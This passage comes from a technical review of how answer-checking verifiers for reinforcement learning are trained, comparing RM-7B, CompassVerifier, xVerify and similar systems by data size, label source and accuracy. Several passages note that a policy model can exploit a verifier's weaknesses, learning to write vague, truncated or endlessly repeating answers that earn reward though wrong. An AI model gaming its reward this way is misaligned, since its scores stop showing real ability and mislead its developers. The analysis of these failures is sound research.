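*TinyV* (2025) describes a verifier trained to recognize right answers that a rule-based verifier would reject. Its training data contains real and synthetic examples of such answers, along with wrong answers.

### One model per subject

Developers still train separate verifiers for separate subjects. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a search agent, a language model that looks up information before answering, built by a team at the Chinese company Tencent. The team checks deterministic answers by exact matching. For answers that can take several valid forms, it uses binary cross-entropy to train separate reward models for mathematics, logic and science that predict whether an answer means the same as the reference.

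The Tencent team doesn't report how much data these verifiers used, who labelled it or how accurate they are, and doesn't compare them with one verifier for all subjects. In a related test, the team replaced four subject-specific teacher models with a single general one, and the search agent did worse on most benchmarks. But those teachers show the agent how to solve problems, which takes much more subject knowledge than comparing two answers, so the result doesn't establish whether verifiers should be split by subject.

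The table collects the published details of the verifiers built for one subject or a narrow group of subjects.

| Verifier | Subject | Training examples | Source of labels | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, Classic RM | Mathematics | About 800,000 | Not stated | 84.4% accuracy in spot checks |
| Kimi, Chain-of-Thought RM | Mathematics | About 800,000, with reasoning | Not stated | 98.5% accuracy in spot checks |
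| Seed-Verifier | Mostly mathematics | None described | Follows written principles | 82.7% accuracy on 456 difficult samples |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | Mostly mathematics | Not stated | Not stated | 99.3% accuracy on the same samples |
| HuatuoGPT-o1's 8B verifier | Medicine | 20,000 | Not stated | Over 90% accuracy |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Mathematics | About 20,000, from 1,000 questions | GPT-4o | Precision 0.73, recall 0.62 on responses that Math-Verify rejected |
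| Tencent's reward models | Mathematics, logic, science | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The table can't separate the effect of data from the effect of the base model. The two verifiers trained on only 20,000 examples are less accurate than the Chain-of-Thought RM, and the amount of data may be the reason. Plausibly, 20,000 examples are enough to reach 90% and the last few points take many more, since rare notations turn up only in large datasets. But those two verifiers also started from models with 8 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and every developer used a different test. At most, the Kimi result sets an upper limit on the number of examples needed, since 800,000 were enough to reach 98.5% in the team's own checks with that base model and written-out reasoning.

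## Can a larger model supply the labels?

Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label a few thousand responses for their small mathematics verifier. Su and colleagues applied the same idea to ExamQA's college exam questions in 48 subjects. A large language model judged whether each response matched the reference answer, and they trained a model a tenth of its size to reproduce these judgements, without any human-labelled data.

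### Collecting verdicts during a training run

The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters. Su and colleagues started an ordinary reinforcement learning run on 40,000 ExamQA questions, with the base model Qwen2.5-7B as the policy model. The policy model wrote four responses to each question. The teacher received the question, the reference answer and the last line of each response, where the policy model was supposed to put its answer, and replied YES or NO. Its instructions were to reply NO if the response was unclear or incomplete, so doubtful cases became negative labels.

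These verdicts were the rewards for the run, so the policy model improved during it. The researchers also kept every verdict, along with the question, the reference and the response. Four responses to each of 40,000 questions made 160,000 labelled examples, a fifth of the number that Moonshot AI used for each Kimi verifier. Su and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these examples in a single pass, with cross-entropy loss on the verdict alone, and named the resulting verifier RM-7B. They left the 40,000 questions out of their later experiments, so RM-7B never judged answers to questions it had trained on.

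Training a small verifier this way saves computation only if the developer uses it more than once. One of the main experiments has 30,000 questions with four responses each, so it needs 120,000 verdicts, fewer than the 160,000 the teacher produced to train RM-7B. For a single run of this size, using the teacher to judge the responses directly would take less computation.

The two versions of the paper describe the 160,000 examples differently. According to the published paper, all 40,000 questions came from ExamQA, but according to the March 2025 preprint by Su and colleagues, half came from a collection of school mathematics problems. RM-7B's main results on exam questions are identical in both versions, so the verifier was probably the same and only the description changed. If the preprint is right, only 80,000 of the responses RM-7B learned from were to exam questions, and the rest were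 to mathematics problems.

### Why use a policy model that keeps changing?

Su and colleagues had the teacher label answers from a policy model as it improved. Using one fixed model would have been simpler, but they argue that an improving model gives more varied responses, with different levels of accuracy and messier formatting, which may make the verifier more robust.

The share of correct responses probably almost doubled while the researchers were collecting data. Qwen2.5-7B answers 15.0% of the test questions correctly before training, and a similar run on 30,000 questions, with the same algorithm and the same yes-or-no verdicts from the teacher, raised this to 28.4%. A fixed sample from the untrained model would have contained far fewer correct answers for the verifier to learn from.

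A policy model in training also drifts towards whatever earns a reward, including wrong answers that look acceptable. Some of these end up in the data with the label NO, and a verifier needs such examples in its training. However, the policy model here was adapting to the teacher's weaknesses. RM-7B may have different weaknesses, which would show up only when a policy model was trained against it.

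These are plausible reasons, but Su and colleagues did not train a second verifier on a fixed sample of the same size, so it is unclear how much the changing policy model contributed.

### A reward between 0 and 1

RM-7B can give a yes-or-no verdict or a soft reward. For the soft reward, the training software reads the probabilities that RM-7B assigns to the two possible verdicts, where 1 stands for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect":

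$$r = \frac{p(1)}{p(0)+p(1)}$$

Suppose RM-7B compares (a + 2)(a − 2) with a² − 4 and gives "correct" a probability of 0.63, "incorrect" 0.27 and all other tokens 0.10. The soft reward is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.7, which leaves out the tokens that aren't verdicts. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) had already used the probability of the token "Yes" as a score, for verifiers that judge solutions without a reference answer.

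Su and colleagues define the yes-or-no reward as a single verdict sampled from the same probabilities. In this example, it would be 1 about 70% of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is also 0.7. REINFORCE, the simplest of their training algorithms, follows the gradient formula given earlier, so both kinds of reward should move the policy model in the same direction on average. The soft reward just removes the randomness of sampling. If the software instead always picks the more probable verdict, the yes-or-no reward here would be 1 and would not reflect the verifier's uncertainty.

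Most soft rewards are close to 0 or 1. In a sample of 3,000 from mathematics training, 73.8% were below 0.1 and 17.3% were 0.9 or higher. Su and colleagues report the remaining share as 9.8%, but the counts they list for that range add up to 266, or 8.9%.

This sample does little to explain why soft rewards work, because they didn't improve results in mathematics. With RM-7B and the RLOO algorithm, the policy model scored 62.9% with soft rewards and 63.0% with yes-or-no verdicts. Soft rewards improved scores on exam questions by 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the verifier and the algorithm, but Su and colleagues don't give the spread of rewards for those questions. It may well be wider than in mathematics, since it's harder to decide whether two phrases from law or medicine match than whether two numbers do.

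The advantage also depends on the algorithm. The preprint includes exam-question results for REINFORCE++ that the published paper leaves out. With this algorithm, RM-7B's soft rewards gave 29.0% and its yes-or-no verdicts gave 29.1%. The teacher's soft rewards gave 28.8%, which was worse than the 30.3% from its verdicts.

### How often is the teacher right?

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answers only 22.6% of the ExamQA test questions correctly, so it would be a poor judge without the reference answers. Su and colleagues tested how well it judges with those answers by comparing its verdicts, and GPT-4o's, with human judgements of 500 responses.

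| Subject group | Responses | Kappa, Qwen2.5-72B | Kappa, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences | 98 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 89.1% |
| Humanities | 21 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 99.0% |
| Science and engineering | 163 | 0.868 | 0.860 | 94.2% |
| Social sciences | 129 | 0.850 | 0.800 | 93.7% |
| Unclassified | 89 | 0.753 | 0.861 | 91.8% |
| All | 500 | 0.827 | 0.834 | 92.9% |

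Both models have an overall kappa above 0.81, the threshold for almost perfect agreement. But the teacher disagreed with people on about 7% of responses, which matters more when few responses are right. Its accuracy of 92.9% and kappa of 0.827 imply a chance agreement of 0.59. If the teacher and the people had similar standards, each would have accepted about 29% of responses. If the teacher's errors were also split evenly between false positives and false negatives, about one in eight of the responses it accepted would be wrong.

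Qwen's agreement with people was lowest in the applied sciences, which are mainly medical subjects. GPT-4o also did worst there. With only 98 responses, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen's kappa runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.88, so the gap to the other groups could be due to chance. A larger check is still worthwhile because basic medicine is the most common subject in the test set.

Asking the teacher several times and taking a majority vote doesn't help. On a smaller set of 100 responses, a single verdict from Qwen had a kappa of 0.857 with human judgements, and majority votes over two to ten verdicts scored between 0.810 and 0.857. Voting removes random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time.

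The two models may share some of those mistakes. Across all 6,000 test questions, Qwen and GPT-4o agreed at a kappa above 0.87, which is higher than either model's agreement with people on the 500 responses. Inconsistent human judgements could also explain the difference, but it is still a reason not to count GPT-4o's agreement as fully independent support.

The human check covers only ExamQA's short answers. For school mathematics problems, whose references are 30 to 50 words long, Su and colleagues compared the two models with each other (kappa above 0.85) but not with people. They leave longer answers, such as olympiad proofs, to future work.

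A reasonable answer in ExamQA can fail to match the reference, because the dataset began as a multiple-choice collection and Su and colleagues removed the answer options. One psychology question asks for the category of an activity in which students "bomb" each other with compliments. The reference is "Self-awareness guidance". A student who could see the options might pick this easily, but without them "positive reinforcement" or "a group-building exercise" would be reasonable replies, and the teacher should mark both wrong because neither matches the reference. This probably contributes to the low scores on ExamQA, and it limits what a model can learn from accurate labels.

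### How good were the policy models?

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 exam questions with several sources of reward and three algorithms. REINFORCE uses the reward as it is. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same question. GRPO subtracts the average reward of all responses to the question and divides by their standard deviation. The table gives accuracy on the 6,000 test questions.

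| Source of reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rule | 24.2% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not fine-tuned, soft | 10.9% | 0.3% | 27.1% |
| Teacher, yes or no | 26.6% | 28.4% | 25.5% |
| Teacher, soft | 30.3% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| RM-7B, yes or no | 27.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| RM-7B, soft | 31.2% | 30.0% | 30.3% |

RM-7B was about as useful as its teacher. With yes-or-no verdicts, both average 26.8% over the three algorithms. RM-7B's 0.9-point lead with soft rewards under REINFORCE is too small to distinguish from chance. The choice of test questions alone gives the difference a standard error of about 0.8 points, and training runs vary as well. The 3.3-point lead under GRPO is less likely to be chance, but Su and colleagues report only one result for each setting.

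Both verifiers beat the exact-match rule under every algorithm. Under REINFORCE, the rule added little over fine-tuning the policy model directly on the reference answers, which reached 23.1% without reinforcement learning.

The model without fine-tuning gave the strangest results. Training with it under REINFORCE lowered the policy model's score below its initial 15.0%, and under RLOO the score collapsed. Under GRPO, however, the model without fine-tuning did as well as the teacher, which has ten times as many parameters.

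Su and colleagues suggest that small models are underconfident. They may give right responses a very low probability of being correct, even when their yes-or-no verdict would be accurate. GRPO can compensate for this. Suppose two right responses get soft rewards of 0.10 and two wrong ones get 0.02. The mean is 0.06 and the standard deviation 0.04, so GRPO computes

$$\frac{0.10-0.06}{0.04}=+1, \qquad \frac{0.02-0.06}{0.04}=-1$$

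These are the same values it would compute for rewards of 1 and 0. RLOO gives each right response about 0.05 instead of 0.67. Plain REINFORCE makes all four responses more likely, including the wrong ones.

Underconfidence alone is unlikely to explain a fall to 0.3%. If the rewards were small but in the right order, training with RLOO would be slow, but it wouldn't remove abilities the model already had. More likely, the verifier scored some wrong responses above right ones, and the policy model learned to produce more of those wrong responses. Su and colleagues don't describe what the failed policy models wrote. GRPO also drew eight responses per question, while the other two algorithms drew four.

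The benefit of fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the algorithm. RM-7B's lead over the untuned model is 20.3 points under REINFORCE but only 3.2 under GRPO. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate of how much the 160,000 labels improved the verifier's judgement, and the larger one includes the damage from badly scaled rewards that the algorithm doesn't rescale. The paper doesn't report a run with the untuned model's yes-or-no verdicts, which would have helped to separate the two effects. A developer who already uses GRPO might try an untuned model first.

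### The teacher also grades the final test

The evaluation is partly circular because the teacher also graded the test answers, giving a single verdict for each. If the teacher tends to accept vague phrases that overlap with the reference, RM-7B would learn to accept them too, and the policy model trained with it would learn to write them. The teacher would then mark those answers correct. A policy model trained with exact match gets no reward for vague phrases, so the comparison would be biased against it.

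Su and colleagues' main evidence against this is the teacher's agreement with people. The strength of that evidence depends on which model wrote the 500 responses, because people may agree with the teacher on ordinary responses but not on ones that a policy model has learned to write for a reward. The paper doesn't name the model, but the agreement figures imply an acceptance rate of about 29%, which is close to the scores of the trained policy models and nearly twice the base model's. The responses may well have come from a trained policy model, in which case people did check the kind of response that a model learns to write for a reward.

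The size of the gap also makes a purely circular result unlikely. Under REINFORCE, RM-7B's soft rewards beat exact match by 7.0 points, and the teacher disagreed with people on 7.1% of responses. For grading errors to produce the whole gap, nearly all of them would have to be cases where the teacher accepted a wrong answer from the policy model trained with RM-7B. Grading errors could more plausibly explain a point or two. The advantage also carried over to other benchmarks, though it was smaller there. Regrading the final answers with GPT-4o would have addressed the objection more directly, at modest cost.

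Grading only the last line can also give a low score to a model that solved the problem. On elementary-school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model, scored 27.6%, while the much smaller and untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.1%. The reasoning model could very likely solve the problems, but its last lines probably often lacked an answer that the grader could use. Part of the rise from 15.0% to 31.2% on exam questions may therefore come from learning what to write in the last line. For the same reason, the 8.6-point lead that the paper reports for its 7B policy model over the 72B teacher is weak evidence of which model knows more. The comparison between verifiers is safer, because all of those policy models were trained on the same questions.

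### General-verifier, taught by Gemini

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, also trained a small verifier for many subjects on a large model's verdicts, because they considered a model like Gemini too expensive to judge every response in a long training run. Their verifier is the general-verifier that did well in Huang and colleagues' static test but gave poor results on the Principia Collection.

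Ma and colleagues collected about 230,000 questions from websites, with answers written by people, in subjects including physics, chemistry and finance. Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model, wrote eight solutions to each question. According to their slides, Gemini then compared its own short answer with the reference, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. The small model learned to reproduce both.

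| | RM-7B | General-verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| Source of the responses | Qwen2.5-7B during reinforcement learning | Gemini itself |
| Training examples | 160,000 | Not given with the method |
| Input | Question, reference, last line of the response | Question, reference, extracted short answer |
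| Output | One-word verdict or soft reward | Written reasoning, then true or false |

Eight solutions to each of the 230,000 questions would provide about 1.8 million possible examples, but Ma and colleagues' description of the verifier doesn't include the number they used. A comparison with the general-verifier therefore can't show whether 160,000 labels are many or few.

The two verifiers also learned from different kinds of mistakes. Gemini is a strong model with a fairly consistent style, so its wrong answers are unlikely to resemble the half-finished lines a 7B base model writes early in training. Extracting a short answer before the comparison removes some of the untidy text, but it brings back the extraction failures of rule-based verifiers. Ma and colleagues give a response a reward of −0.5 if the software can't extract an answer from it. Accepted answers get 1, minus a penalty of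 up to 0.5 if their length differs from the reference's.

Written reasoning helps with answers that need a calculation or a conversion. For example, the general-verifier accepts 4.9 N·m when the reference is 4.9 J, while the rule-based verifier rejects it. But reasoning makes soft rewards less useful. Suzuki (2026), in *SNLP2026*, a talk on RM-7B, points out that the probability of the final verdict means little once a model has reasoned to a conclusion. He suggests using the verdicts of a teacher that reasons first to train a verifier that answers directly. Su and colleagues tried using reinforcement learning to get RM-7B to reason, without written examples to imitate, but the model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's verdicts.

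Ma and colleagues tested their general-verifier on 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted. It accepted 78.7% of them, and a rule-based verifier built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2%. These figures measure recall against Gemini's verdicts, so a verifier that accepted everything would score 100%. The rule-based verifier's figure is also unusually low. Huang and colleagues measured 47% recall for Math-Verify on questions from the same collection, with responses from a different model. Su and colleagues give no comparable figure for RM-7B, so it isn't possible to compare how closely the two small models copied their teachers.

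Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 120 steps with each source of reward. The model trained with the general-verifier outscored the one trained with rules by 2.0 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of many subjects, by 1.5 and 0.4 points on two sets of graduate-level questions, and by 0.4 points on mathematics. These gains are much smaller than those on ExamQA, but the circularity objection doesn't apply to them in the same way, because the first three tests are multiple-choice and GPT-4o, not the teacher, checked the mathematics answers. The advantage might have grown with more training. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained with rules stopped improving at about step 60, while the one trained with the general-verifier was still improving.

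## Can better-chosen examples replace more examples?

Once a larger model supplies the verdicts, another 100,000 labels cost little more than computing time. But many of them would hardly change the verifier. Under the binary cross-entropy loss given earlier, one example moves the verifier's raw score z (the number that the sigmoid turns into a probability) in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - c$$

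where p is the verifier's probability and c the label, as before. Suppose the reference is a² − 4. If the response is also a² − 4 and the verifier already gives it 0.99, the gradient is −0.01. If the response is (a + 2)(a − 2) and the verifier gives it 0.10, the gradient is −0.90, ninety times as large. A developer who can find the responses that a verifier misjudges should therefore need far fewer examples.

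Wrong labels also produce large gradients. If the easy response is mislabelled "incorrect", the gradient is +0.99, which pushes the verifier away from a correct verdict. Labelling models make most of their mistakes on hard responses, so a developer who selects hard examples also needs a reliable way to label them.

### xVerify: varied responses, with people checking doubtful labels

To get varied responses for *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models answer questions from 24 datasets, which ranged from olympiad mathematics to trivia and sentiment classification. They used eight prompt templates, which differed in whether they included five solved examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or required the response to end with a fixed sentence. This produced 191,600 responses.

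The researchers kept 36,941 of these for training and set others aside for testing. They describe this step only as filtering and preprocessing, so it is unclear whether they favoured difficult responses. The responses are more varied than the questions. For example, the training portion of the 2024 AIME has only 20 problems, but the final training set contains 1,333 examples from it, about 67 per problem.

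GPT-4o labelled every response twice, using a different prompt each time. People then checked the training examples on which the two verdicts differed, along with the harder mathematics problems. They also checked every example in the test sets. The work took eight annotators 15 days, or about 960 person-hours at eight hours a day.

On the test set, GPT-4o, prompted to reason, disagreed with the final labels on about 3% of responses, and on about 4% in mathematics, which gives an idea of how many errors these checks can catch. Some errors probably remain in the training set because, except on the harder mathematics problems, nobody checked a label if GPT-4o had made the same mistake twice.

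### CompassVerifier: discarding the easy cases

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selected examples for difficulty. The researchers collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, judged each response without writing out any reasoning, and Math-Verify also judged responses on some mathematics datasets. The researchers discarded a response when all the judges agreed, because even weak models could judge it.

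DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then judged the disputed responses under several prompts, reasoning each time. If all its verdicts on a response agreed, the response went into the training pool. The researchers found no single prompt that worked for every dataset, so some datasets went through another round with prompts written specifically for them, such as Chinese prompts for Chinese trivia questions.

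After the researchers removed duplicates, people labelled the roughly 5,000 responses still in dispute. Most were wrong answers, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that language models accept answers too readily. The labelled responses mainly went into VerifierBench, a test set of 2,817 examples that is separate from Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench.

The training pool supplied 54,420 examples, about 4% of the responses collected. Their labels come from DeepSeek-V3, and what makes them fairly reliable is that the model reached the same verdict under every prompt. But this rule also leaves out the cases that confuse DeepSeek-V3, which a verifier most needs to learn. The researchers made up for this with synthetic examples. They added 18,118 with rewritten formulas and 24,294 based on common errors, for a final training set of 96,832. (One passage in their appendix gives the second figure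 as 224,294, but the published total only adds up with 24,294.)

### Rewriting examples

Both teams used language models to write altered versions of their examples. This produces hard cases with known labels with little effort, because a correct answer stays correct when only its form changes.

**Equivalent formulas.** Training examples that rewrite an answer in equivalent forms target the false negatives that unfamiliar notation causes. For xVerify, GPT-4o wrote three to five versions of an answer. The example in the prompt rewrites 2700 as 2.7 × 10³ and "Two thousand seven hundred". For CompassVerifier, DeepSeek-V3 wrote one to three versions, for instance by rationalising a denominator, which would turn 1/√2 into √2/2. A symbolic algebra program checked each version, and experts reviewed a sample. However, the program can only confirm formulas it can parse, so the most awkward notations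 may still be missing.

Chen and colleagues reworded the sentences that state the answer. For example, they changed "The answer is B" to "The most appropriate answer is B", put the B in a box, or inserted a colon before it. They combined 20 phrasings, 18 ways of marking the answer and 5 separators into more than 1,000 patterns. Hugging Face's old evaluator depended on one fixed sentence, and a verifier trained on these patterns is less likely to do so.

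They also replaced the letters of multiple-choice options with Roman or Arabic numerals, and added or removed wrong options. One question asks which kind of map would show the global distribution of coal. The reference is "III", and the verifier has to accept "The answer is (III) thematic map."

The final xVerify training set has 43,204 examples, including 6,264 altered multiple-choice questions. Augmentation added almost exactly that many examples, so the rewritten formulas and sentences probably replaced existing examples or were already in the earlier count.

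To vary the prompts, Liu and colleagues had language models paraphrase and restructure them across more than 20 types of task. They also cut out parts of long reasoning texts, such as the first 20%, 40% or 60%. Neither step is listed separately in the training-set total, so both presumably changed existing examples.

Experts reviewed 5,000 labelled examples and explained why the judging model had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these explanations into more than 20 categories and used DeepSeek-V3 to turn them into 34 templates for new examples. One pattern concerns long sequences that must match exactly. In a case from VerifierBench, a model sorted 17 words alphabetically with one mistake, putting "octennial" before "ocean". A verifier that goes by overall similarity would accept this answer.

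Other patterns come in pairs, where the correct verdict depends on the question. An unsimplified formula counts as correct if it equals the reference, unless the question asks for the simplest form. Training on both cases teaches the verifier to consider what the question asks for, as well as whether the answer matches the reference.

### How much did the additions help?

Chen and colleagues report no experiment that removes any of their augmentations. Liu and colleagues tested two of their own augmentations by training the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier with and without them. The table gives accuracy on VerifierBench. The numbers of examples are sums of the published counts and assume that each run used all the examples of its kind.

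| Training data | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base set | 54,420 | 84.0% |
| Base set and formulas | 72,538 | 86.7% |
| Base set and common errors | 78,714 | 86.4% |
| All three | 96,832 | 87.5% |

Together the additions removed about a fifth of the verifier's errors. With all three kinds of data, the 3-billion-parameter CompassVerifier scored 85.0%, slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter version trained on the base set alone.

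The two augmentations seem to overlap, though Liu and colleagues call them synergistic. They add 2.7 and 2.4 points separately but only 3.5 together. Some overlap is unsurprising because several of the common errors also involve equivalent formulas. Once the formulas were in the data, adding the common-error examples raised the score by 0.8 points, which could be chance on a test of this size.

The ablation also changes both the kind of examples and their number. The full set is 78% larger than the base set, and because training made one pass through the data, more examples also meant more updates. Liu and colleagues don't report a run with 42,412 additional ordinary examples, which would show how much of the gain comes from the kind of example and how much from the number.

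No ablation tests the varied prompts separately, and the indirect evidence is mixed. When Liu and colleagues switched to the prompt that comes with VerifyBench, CompassVerifier's accuracy stayed above 86% on the benchmark's hard set, while xVerify and RM-7B failed to follow the instructions at all. When Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried another prompt on the same set in *SCI-Verifier*, the 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier fell from 87.5% to 80.3%. Training on varied prompts may prevent complete failure, but a verifier trained this way can still lose accuracy when the wording changes.

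### Selected examples against larger datasets

RM-7B is a useful comparison for the middle CompassVerifier because the two are about the same size and both derive from Qwen2.5. Su and colleagues trained RM-7B on 160,000 teacher labels without selecting for difficulty, and it scored 78.5% on VerifierBench. CompassVerifier scored 84.0% after training on the base set alone, which has about a third as many examples.

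This favours selection, but the test suits CompassVerifier better. Its training examples came from the same pipeline as the test, with many of the same source datasets. RM-7B was trained on the last lines of responses to exam questions, but had to judge puzzles, long sequences and truncated text on VerifierBench. This mismatch could explain the gap as much as the choice of difficult examples. A fairer test, which Liu and colleagues don't report, would train the same model on 54,420 responses drawn at random from the original 1.3 million, with labels from the same teacher.

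Zheng and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. They built a scientific verifier from about 14,000 examples in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. Language models labelled most of the examples, people labelled some, and the researchers dropped those on which the models strongly disagreed. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on this set and another on a reward-model dataset of more than 180,000 examples.

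The larger dataset gave reasonable results after ordinary fine-tuning, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its size. When they added reinforcement learning, the larger dataset helped much less than their own. They blame its uneven quality and conclude that such data needs filtering. A set less than a tenth as large can be the better choice, at least on their tests. But they built one of the three tests themselves, using the same methods as for their training data, and the two datasets differ in subject and format as well as quality.

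Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *CoSineVerifier*, instead trained on disputed cases. They started with 1.14 million responses and had three models, including the largest CompassVerifier, judge each one three times. They kept the 63,374 responses (under 6%) on which at least one of the nine verdicts differed. If more than three differed, OpenAI's o3 decided the label by majority vote.

This filter changed the mix of subjects as well as the difficulty. It kept about 3% of the responses from the mathematics data but 61% of those from KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to need little background knowledge. A developer who wants a mathematics verifier might lose most of the relevant examples unless the filter runs separately for each subject.

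Disagreement also picks out faulty questions. When Feng and colleagues had language models sort the disputed cases by type of error, about 6% involved a defective question or reference answer. No label is really right for these cases, but they can produce gradients as large as those from useful hard examples. CompassVerifier's pipeline avoids many of them by leaving out cases that DeepSeek-V3 can't judge consistently, but this also removes some good hard cases. Neither team compared the two kinds of selection by training on both.

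The disputed cases were also spread very unevenly across error types. Five types made up about 85% of them, while responses that broke off in the middle made up 0.085%, or about 54 examples. Feng and colleagues had o3 write 10,000 more examples of the rarer types. They report that their verifier did worse without these added examples, but they tested a version that can run Python code, so the benefit may differ for a verifier that only reads and judges.

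To train the version with Python, the researchers also collected examples that it got wrong. In each of four rounds, o3 wrote new questions modelled on the current hard cases, and the researchers kept only those the verifier failed. This produced 9,456 examples for reinforcement learning. Unlike a fixed dataset, this method selects questions that the verifier itself gets wrong, whereas the responses on which Qwen2.5 models disagree may be easy for a different model.

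### Training-set sizes compared

The table lists the published training-set sizes of the main verifiers discussed so far. General-verifier, Seed-Thinking-Verifier and the Tencent reward models are missing because their developers don't give training-set sizes.

| Verifier | Training examples | Source of labels | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, Classic RM | About 800,000 | Not stated | Not stated |
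| Kimi, Chain-of-Thought RM | About 800,000, with reasoning | Not stated | A Kimi model |
| RM-7B | 160,000 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| CompassVerifier | 96,832 | DeepSeek-V3; templates based on human analysis | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B |
| CoSineVerifier, without tools | About 73,000 | Votes of three models; o3 for disputed cases and synthetic examples | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B |
| xVerify | 43,204 | GPT-4o, partly checked by people | 14 models, 0.5B to 32B |
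| HuatuoGPT-o1's 8B verifier | 20,000 | Not stated | Llama-3.1-8B |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | About 20,000, with reasoning | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| SCI-Verifier | About 14,000 | Mostly language models, some people | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base |

Dividing these sizes by the verifiers' accuracy would be misleading because the developers used different tests. The choice of test can affect the score more than any difference between the verifiers. For example, the smallest xVerify model scored 96.9% on its own test set and 79.8% on VerifierBench.

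The base model matters too. All three sizes of CompassVerifier were trained on the same data, but the 32-billion-parameter version scored 5.8 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter one. The choice of teacher also matters, because teachers differ in accuracy and a verifier learns some of its teacher's mistakes.

Even the definition of a correct response varies between datasets. Suppose a response gives the right answer, starts to check it and breaks off. Under the xVerify annotation rules, it still counts as correct. Under the VerifierBench rules, a clearly truncated response is invalid, and the main results count invalid responses as incorrect. A verifier that had learned the xVerify rules perfectly would therefore lose points on VerifierBench for such responses.

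Examples also differ in how much work they involve. RM-7B's examples are one-word verdicts, while those for the Chain-of-Thought RM include written reasoning.

### The missing learning curve

No learning curve from 2025 or 2026 has turned up for a verifier that sees a reference answer. Any of these teams could produce one with a modest experiment, by training one base model on increasing numbers of labels.

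The closest evidence shows how a judge that doesn't use a reference answer improves with more training examples. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes a rubric, a list of criteria for comparing responses, and a second model uses it to predict which response people would prefer. The second model improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, then stayed flat up to 20,000. The model that writes the rubrics gained even less from more data, with the system's score rising from 85.6 at 1,000 examples to 86.0 at 12,000.

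According to the paper, the judge needs little training because the rubric specifies what to look for. A reference answer may do the same for a verifier, which would fit the good results from training sets of 14,000 to 20,000 examples. But this is only an analogy, since predicting preferences doesn't require a judge to recognise hundreds of mathematical notations, as checking answers can.

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) argues for more data. It notes that many recent evaluators learn a single task from a small dataset, and proposes large-scale training on five tasks, including checking answers against a reference. It argues for this partly because training on many tasks at scale has helped models generalise in the past. A verifier trained on a small, well-chosen dataset could work well enough for one narrow use but poorly for others.

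Average accuracy could also level off while the verifier still fails on rare cases. Responses in which endless repetition hides the answer made up only 0.013% of Feng and colleagues' disputed cases, or about 8 out of 63,374. A random sample of 3,000 would probably contain none, and failing on them would barely lower the verifier's average accuracy. A policy model in training could still learn to produce such responses if the verifier accepted them. For rare cases like this, a few hundred examples written for the purpose would probably help more than another 100,000 ordinary ones. A useful learning curve would have to report accuracy separately for each type of answer and error.

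## Can training a verifier be avoided?

All the verifiers in the last table began as general language models that could already compare answers to some degree. Fine-tuning improved them, but a developer can also get a usable reward without it by prompting a stronger model, writing down corrections for the mistakes a model keeps making, or using the policy model's own probabilities instead of verdicts.

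### Prompting a strong general model

The Principia answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed are also a hard test for language models. Two GPT-OSS models wrote the 168 answers. The human annotators accepted 75 and rejected 93. Aggarwal and colleagues mention 13 model-based verifiers and list results for nine.

| Verifier | Fine-tuned to verify | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
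|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier, 3B | Yes | 81.55% | 90.7% | 65.3% |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | Yes | 82.74% | 83.1% | 93.2% |
| CompassVerifier, 7B | Yes | 88.69% | 93.8% | 80.0% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | Yes | 91.66% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 92.26% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 93.45% | 92.2% | 94.7% |
| o3 | No | 94.05% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 94.64% | 95.8% | 92.0% |
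| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 95.24% | 97.2% | 92.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B made 8 mistakes and the largest CompassVerifier made 14. Qwen3-4B made 13, although it has an eighth as many parameters as that CompassVerifier and was not trained for the task. Aggarwal and colleagues recommend a general model as the verifier when training on answers like these, and attribute the fine-tuned verifiers' results mainly to low recall. This explanation fits CompassVerifier, whose smallest version rejected more than a third of the right answers. General-verifier has the opposite fault, accepting 14 wrong answers where GPT-OSS-120B accepted 2. Its published figures also seem to add up only if it gave no usable verdict on ten items.

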